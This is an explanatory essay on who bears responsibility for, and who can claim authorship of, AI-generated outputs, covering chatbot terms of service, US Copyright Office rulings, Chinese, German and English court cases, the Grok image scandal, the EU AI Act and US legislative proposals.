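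### What users agree to

*Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examines the terms of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Le Chat and DeepSeek from the perspective of an EU consumer. It covers 21 documents, in the versions in force on 6 November 2025. Two annotators per service answered 59 questions, then resolved their differences with an adjudicator.

All six sets of terms make the user solely responsible for inputs and outputs, and liable if a third party complains about either. In these terms, no company accepts liability for outputs or explains how users could control them. A user whose output breaks the rules can lose their account. All six companies decline to promise that the service will be accurate or fit for any purpose, even to paying customers.

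Pandit and colleagues accept that it could be fair to hold users responsible for inputs, since users decide what to type. They object to holding users responsible for outputs, because an output also depends on the training data, the system prompt and filters that users can't inspect. EU law treats a consumer contract term as unfair if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance at the consumer's expense. Pandit and colleagues consider several of the terms potentially unfair, but a court or consumer authority would have to decide.

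The companies have a reasonable point that they can't see whether a user prints a picture in a textbook or passes it off as news. But the terms also cover outputs the user never publishes.

These terms don't bind third parties. Njeri Mwangi, the invented botanist in the fake photograph, never accepted them, so they can't remove any claim she has against the company. They can only settle who bears the cost afterwards, usually through an indemnity, a promise to cover someone else's losses. If a court ordered the company to pay her €20,000, the company would have to pay her and could then try to recover the money from the man who made the picture, but it might fail if he had no money or if a court held the term unfair.

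*Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) found indemnities of this kind in the terms of several AI coding tools, including Replit, Cursor and JetBrains. Anthropic's consumer terms limit the company's liability to $100 or the amount the customer has paid, whichever is greater. OpenAI, by contrast, offers some business customers an indemnity against certain claims over outputs, but not if the customer switched off or ignored the safety features. This exception assigns responsibility according to control, since a customer who disables a filter has taken over part of the company's job. The offer itself probably reflects bargaining power more than control, because businesses can take their money elsewhere and consumers rarely negotiate.

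### Whether a prompt makes its writer an author

The same contracts usually give users whatever rights the company has in an output. OpenAI's terms add "if any", because a company can't transfer a copyright that doesn't exist.

In January 2025 the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* concluded that, with the technology then generally available, prompts alone don't give users enough control to make them authors of the output. American copyright protects the way someone expresses an idea, not the idea itself. In the Office's view, a prompt conveys ideas, and the system determines how they are expressed.

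The Office tested this with a long prompt for a cat in glasses and a robe, reading a Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe. Google's Gemini drew the cat and the pipe but left out the highly detailed wood the prompt asked for. The cat's breed, pose and expression came from Gemini rather than the prompt, as did the human hand holding the newspaper. A second run produced a very different cat. The Office adds that users have even less control when a system rewrites their prompts internally.

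Revising a prompt hundreds of times doesn't help a user claim copyright in the output, because American copyright doesn't reward effort, and the US Copyright Office compares each new attempt to rolling the dice again. Picking the best result doesn't help either. The law professor Daniel Gervais gave the Office the example of a shopper who wants a picture of an elephant at sunset and finds one in a gallery. Choosing the picture doesn't make the shopper its author.

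Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Jon Sprigman and Matthew Sag disagreed, arguing that someone whose instructions are detailed enough for the output to reflect her own conception should count as its author. Some commenters compared prompting to nature photography, in which a photographer can't decide when an animal will walk into the frame. The Office replied that the photographer still chooses the angle, location and exposure.

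The Office's best evidence that prompts give users too little control is the details that the system filled in, such as the cat's breed. These are the same gaps that make "a botanist" an underspecified prompt. The different cat on the second run is weaker evidence, because a user who fixes the seed gets the same cat every time but still hasn't decided its breed. The Office says that control matters more than predictability. It accepts that users may be authors of what they contribute when they supply their own drawing and it remains visible in the output, or when they edit or arrange the results creatively. It also accepts that better tools could change its conclusion about prompts.

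### Six hundred and twenty-four prompts

Jason Allen is challenging the Copyright Office's position in a federal court in Colorado. In 2022 he entered at least 624 prompts into Midjourney, used Photoshop and enlarging software to revise the picture he liked best, and won a prize with it at a state fair. The Office offered to register his own contributions if he disclaimed what Midjourney had generated. He refused, and in September 2024 he sued.

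The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) compares Allen to a collector who commissions a painting, gives general directions and turns down several attempts. In another of the brief's examples, the prompt "white bunny with low ears" and a few more words produced four rabbits, several with upright ears and one missing an ear. Allen had declined to disclose his prompts, comparing disclosure to explaining a magic trick, so the Office could not check how closely his picture followed them.

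Allen argues that the Office applies a double standard, since photographers get copyright even when chance shapes the result. According to IP & Media Law Updates' *Copyrighting AI and Art* (2026), both sides had finished their written arguments by May 2026, but the court had not yet ruled. The ruling may have limited reach because the Office's brief sets aside models released since early 2025 that let users edit a picture step by step in plain English. Allen's version of Midjourney only let him accept a whole picture or try again.

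Ankit Sahni, whose company sued the Office on 8 May 2026, may have a stronger case. He gave an AI tool his own photograph of a sunset and had it apply the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. His photograph is human work, and its composition is still visible in the result. Both men ask the courts to overturn an administrative decision, so a win might only require the Office to look more closely at each applicant's choices.

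The courts have settled that a machine can't be an author. A federal appeals court ruled so in March 2025, in a case where the applicant, Stephen Thaler, had claimed no human contribution. The Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal on 2 March 2026.

### A Chinese court reaches the opposite result

The Beijing Internet Court decided *Li v. Liu* on 27 November 2023. A blogger had illustrated a poem with a picture of a young woman that Li had generated with Stable Diffusion. Li showed the court how the picture was made. Li had downloaded a model and an add-on file made by other people, written a prompt describing the woman, the evening light and the look of the film, and set the guidance scale to 9. Li then reduced the add-on's weight, changed the seed by one and added more words to the prompt.

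According to CMS's *China*, a law firm's case summary, the court held that Li was the author because Li had configured the model and selected the result. It also held that Li had to disclose the use of AI. The blogger had to apologise and pay compensation. The Beijing judges treated Li's steps as evidence of intellectual creation, whereas the Office would probably have called many of them further rolls of the dice.

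Li copied the negative prompt (a list of things the model should avoid) from another user's forum post, except for its opening group of terms. The copied terms included "old", "fat" and "darkskin", so a stranger helped determine what kind of woman could appear, much as a developer might through a system prompt. Li, however, could read the list and delete any word.

Later Chinese rulings show that users don't automatically win copyright claims over generated images. *Another Chinese court finds that AI-generated images can be protected by copyright* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that a court in Changshu ruled in a user's favour. *A Chinese court finds that AI-generated images are not protected by copyright* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that a court in nearby Zhangjiagang rejected a claim to pictures of butterfly-shaped chairs because the claimant could not document the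 creative process, and chairs generated again for comparison came out very different. The Beijing Internet Court has also become stricter about proof. *Beijing Internet Court requires evidence of creative effort to claim copyright protection* (SLW) describes a case in which it rejected a reconstruction that a user had made after the event, and the user lost again on appeal.

Copyright in a prompt is a separate question from copyright in the picture it produces. A Shanghai court refused to protect a set of Midjourney prompts because they were unordered lists of common artistic terms, according to China IP Law Update's *Shanghai Huangpu District People’s Court* (2026). A Chinese user may thus own a picture but not the prompt behind it. The U.S. Copyright Office accepts that a sufficiently creative prompt can have copyright even when the picture doesn't.

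### Liability without authorship

A user who isn't the author of a generated picture can still be liable for it. If an American editor prints a generated picture of an orchid that closely copies a living illustrator's work, the illustrator can sue her, even though she may have no right to stop other publishers from reusing the picture. In the United States, a person can infringe a copyright without meaning to, so showing that the model did the copying would not be a complete defence.

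Law360's *Hachette Gets AI Book Cover IP Claims Tossed, For Now* reports on a freelance artist who accused the publisher Hachette of using AI to make covers derived from his work. A federal judge in New York dismissed the claims because the artist had not shown that the covers were substantially similar to his art. The judge did not excuse Hachette on the ground that AI might have made the covers.

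The two rules are more compatible than they first appear because they serve different purposes. Copyright gives an author control over other people's use of a work, so it makes sense to require a creative contribution from the author. Liability protects the illustrator, who loses as much whether the editor copied the orchid by hand or received it from a machine.

### Song lyrics in Munich

In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a German court had to decide whether the user or OpenAI was responsible for an infringing output. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, sued over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs that ChatGPT could reproduce. OpenAI argued that users were responsible for the outputs because they appear only when users write prompts.

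On 11 November 2025, the Munich I Regional Court held that OpenAI, not its users, was responsible for outputs that reproduced song lyrics. It reasoned that simple prompts had been enough to produce the lyrics, and that OpenAI had selected the training data and had trained and operated the models, which had memorised the words. It also held that storing the lyrics in a model was itself copying, and that Germany's exception for text and data mining didn't cover it. The decision was open to appeal.

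The Munich court's reasoning depends partly on the simplicity of the prompts. A user who asks for a song by its title contributes almost nothing to the words of the output. The reasoning would be much weaker if the user had pasted in the full lyrics and asked for a clean copy. It would also apply less directly to a picture that resembles a protected one only after long and deliberate prompting.

### Watermarks in London

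Getty Images sued Stability AI in England partly because Stable Diffusion sometimes drew Getty's watermarks on new pictures. The model had learned the marks from the many watermarked photographs in its training data. Ordinary users don't want watermarks on their pictures, so this is an unusually clear example of a feature that users caused but didn't choose.

The High Court ruled in Getty Images v Stability AI on 4 November 2025. Stability argued that users were responsible because they controlled the prompts. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith disagreed, because Stability controlled the training of the models it offered and could have kept watermarked pictures out of the training data. She found that some of the watermarks infringed Getty's trade marks, but described her findings as historic and extremely limited. The court saw no evidence that anyone in Britain had produced a watermark with the later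 models in the case.

The judge's findings on the earliest versions of Stable Diffusion covered only people who had used them through Stability's own services. The university group behind the model had also published those versions for download, and the judge didn't hold Stability responsible for that release. Liability for the same parameters could therefore depend on who had made them available.

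Getty dropped its copyright claim over training because it lacked evidence that the training took place in Britain, and dropped its claim over outputs after Stability blocked the relevant prompts. The judge found that the model itself was not an infringing copy because it didn't store Getty's pictures. In December 2025 she allowed Getty to appeal that finding, but the appeal doesn't affect her reasoning about who is responsible for the watermarks.

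### Film characters and Ultraman

Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in Los Angeles in June 2025, and Warner Bros. Discovery followed in September. The studios complain that subscribers can get pictures of characters such as Darth Vader by asking for them. They argue that Midjourney itself copies the characters or, failing that, is liable for its users' copying. They point out that Midjourney already blocks some violent and sexual pictures, so it could block their characters too.

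Midjourney defends its training as fair use, an American exception to copyright. It also points to its terms, which forbid users to infringe other people's rights. It says people may have lawful reasons to draw a famous character, such as commentary or fan art. That is true of some pictures, but Midjourney's terms do not bind the studios, just as they would not bind Dr Mwangi.

If a court decided that users make the copies, the studios would depend on secondary liability, which holds a company responsible for someone else's infringement. One form requires that the company was able to supervise the infringing activity and gained financially from it. The studios could use subscription fees as evidence of that gain. Another form covers contributing to the infringement. Law360's *The Biggest Copyright Rulings Of 2026* (2026) includes a Supreme Court opinion that narrowed this form for internet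 service providers. Midjourney may try to rely on that opinion, but unlike an internet provider, which only carries files, it produces the picture.

Ma, Xu and Wu (2026), in *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*, describe three Chinese judgments involving the Japanese superhero Ultraman, about whether AI platforms can use the legal protection that internet hosts have. In the earliest, of 8 February 2024, the Guangzhou Internet Court held a platform liable because users could get pictures of Ultraman by putting his name in a prompt.

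The Hangzhou Internet Court ruled on a platform where users had uploaded pictures of Ultraman and used them to train add-on files. Because the users had done the copying, the court didn't treat the platform as the direct infringer. It held the platform liable for contributing to the infringement because the platform should have noticed the use of such a famous character, earned money from the service, and had not taken reasonable precautions.

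### The Grok images

From late December 2025, people used xAI's chatbot Grok on X to make sexualised pictures of real women and of children. X's first response, in early January 2026, was to warn users that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. Pandit and colleagues cite this as an example of a company holding only users responsible for outputs.

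The comparison with uploading leaves out the company's role. Someone who uploads a picture already has it, but Grok produced these pictures on xAI's computers and X displayed them. The users were still to blame, and in many countries they had committed a crime, but punishing them afterwards could not stop Grok from producing more such pictures.

The company then made changes that no user could have made. On 9 January it restricted image generation on X to paying subscribers, which made users easier to identify but left the feature in place. Less than a week later it announced technical measures to stop all users, including subscribers, from using Grok to edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. It also said it would block such requests in countries where the results were illegal.

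Regulators focused on the company. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January into whether X had assessed the risks to people in Britain and protected them from illegal content. California's attorney general began an investigation two days later and soon demanded that xAI stop producing the images. On 26 January the European Commission opened proceedings under the Digital Services Act, which obliges very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. In February Ireland's data protection authority began an inquiry into the use of people's personal data.

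Most of these regulators could ask whether X had checked what the feature would do before releasing it, without having to prove that X wanted any particular picture. Google could have done the same kind of check with Gemini's historical prompts.

American federal law divides responsibility differently, between the person who publishes an intimate image and the platform that hosts it. The Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic generated ones. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. This removal duty helps a victim only after the image is public.

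X might also invoke Section 230, the American law that protects websites from many claims over content that other people provide. The protection doesn't cover content that a company is responsible for creating, even "in part". A company that generates a picture has a much weaker argument that it is only a host than one that stores a user's upload.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act assigns duties before any harm occurs, according to each party's role, and it defines those roles differently from everyday industry usage. A "provider" develops a model or system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A "deployer" uses a system in its professional work. A company that offers an image generator to textbook publishers is therefore a provider, and the publishers are deployers.

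| Party | Role under the Act | Main duties relevant to a generated picture |
|---|---|---|
| Company that trains a large image model | Provider of a general-purpose model | Document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content |
| Company that builds an image generator around it | Provider of an AI system | Mark outputs so that software can recognise them as generated |
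| Textbook publisher | Deployer | Disclose realistic fakes of real people, places or events |
| Editor who makes pictures at home for fun | Outside the definition of deployer | None of the above |

Someone who modifies a general-purpose model can become a provider too. Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, this normally happens only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The new provider's duties are then limited to the modification. Training an add-on file takes only a tiny fraction of that, so a hobbyist whose file makes the model show every botanist as a young woman would not take on a provider's duties. The threshold spares hobbyists duties they couldn't meet, but computing power is a poor measure of how much a modification influences the pictures.

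The duty to summarise training content could partly offset the secrecy around commercial datasets. Kochetkov (2026), in *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI*, notes that copyright owners can't inspect a training collection themselves, so the published summary is the only routine information they get. He adds that its level of detail suits regulators better than the people whose work is in the data. An illustrator might learn from the summary that a developer used a certain website, but not whether it used her picture of an orchid.

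The Act came into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Providers of new general-purpose models have had these duties since 2 August 2025, and those whose models were already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's power to fine them began on 2 August 2026. Under the original timetable, the rules on marking outputs and disclosing fakes were due to apply from the same day, as were most of the rules on high-risk uses, such as recruitment. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules and giving existing generators more time to mark their outputs.

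None of these duties entitles an injured person to compensation. A separate EU directive on defective products partly fills this gap by treating software as a product, and it applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Injured people won't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, and anyone who substantially modifies a product can count as its manufacturer. But the directive covers only property damage, loss of data and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, so it would not help an illustrator who lost commissions or a woman botanist left out of a textbook.

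### Proposals in the United States

The United States has no comparable federal law for generative models. Transformer's article *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three major proposals in Congress, none of which had become law by 4 December. One, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable when their models act against third parties in ways nobody intended.

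That would answer a developer who says nobody at the company chose the result, and it would help people who never accepted any terms. But the phrase fits an AI agent that deletes someone's files more easily than it fits a picture. The man who requested the fake photograph of Dr Mwangi intended it, even if nobody else did. Courts might also not regard drawing a male botanist as an action against anyone.

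### The tests side by side

| Rule or case | Who answers, or gets the credit | Main test |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of the six services | User | Contract |
| U.S. Copyright Office on prompts | No author for what the system supplied | Control over expression |
| *Li v. Liu* | User, as author | Creative choices, a looser form of control |
| *GEMA v. OpenAI* | Operator | Control over training and operation |
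| *Getty Images v. Stability AI* | Developer, for the models it offered | Control over training and release |
| Hangzhou ruling on Ultraman | Platform, for contributing | Knowledge, supported by benefit |
| Studios' secondary claim against Midjourney | Midjourney, if the claim succeeds | Knowledge, or control and benefit |
| Take It Down Act | Publisher of the image, then the platform | Knowledge, for the platform's duty |
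| EU AI Act | Each party for its own duties | Control over a stage |

Control is the most common test, but judges and officials apply it to different things. The courts in Munich and London looked at control over a model's training and supply, which users lack. The U.S. Copyright Office looks at control over the details of a single picture, which users and developers both lack. A company can therefore be liable for a picture that no one controlled closely enough to be its author.

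When credit and liability both depend on control, users who control more of the output tend to have more of each. Someone who types a song title is not the author of the lyrics and, under the Munich ruling, is not responsible for reproducing them. If the user instead supplies a drawing and directs every change, they have a stronger claim to the result and less excuse if it copies another artist. The companies' terms, however, give users the same responsibility regardless of how much work they did.

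Knowledge is more useful for harms that come to light gradually. A company may not know that a model can draw a particular character until the character's owner complains, and after that it has less excuse. But if only actual knowledge counted, a company would gain by not testing its model. The Hangzhou court avoided this by asking what the platform should have noticed. Who benefits seldom decides a case alone, since users and publishers also profit from generated pictures, but it helps to show who can afford precautions.

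All these tests decide who is responsible for a wrong that the law already recognises, such as copying a song or faking an intimate picture. A textbook in which every botanist is a man may break none of the rules in the table, even if its publisher could clearly trace the pattern to the developer. A contract could do more than the law here, because a publisher that buys thousands of pictures could require the developer to disclose how often its model draws women and to correct the default if the share falls below an agreed level.
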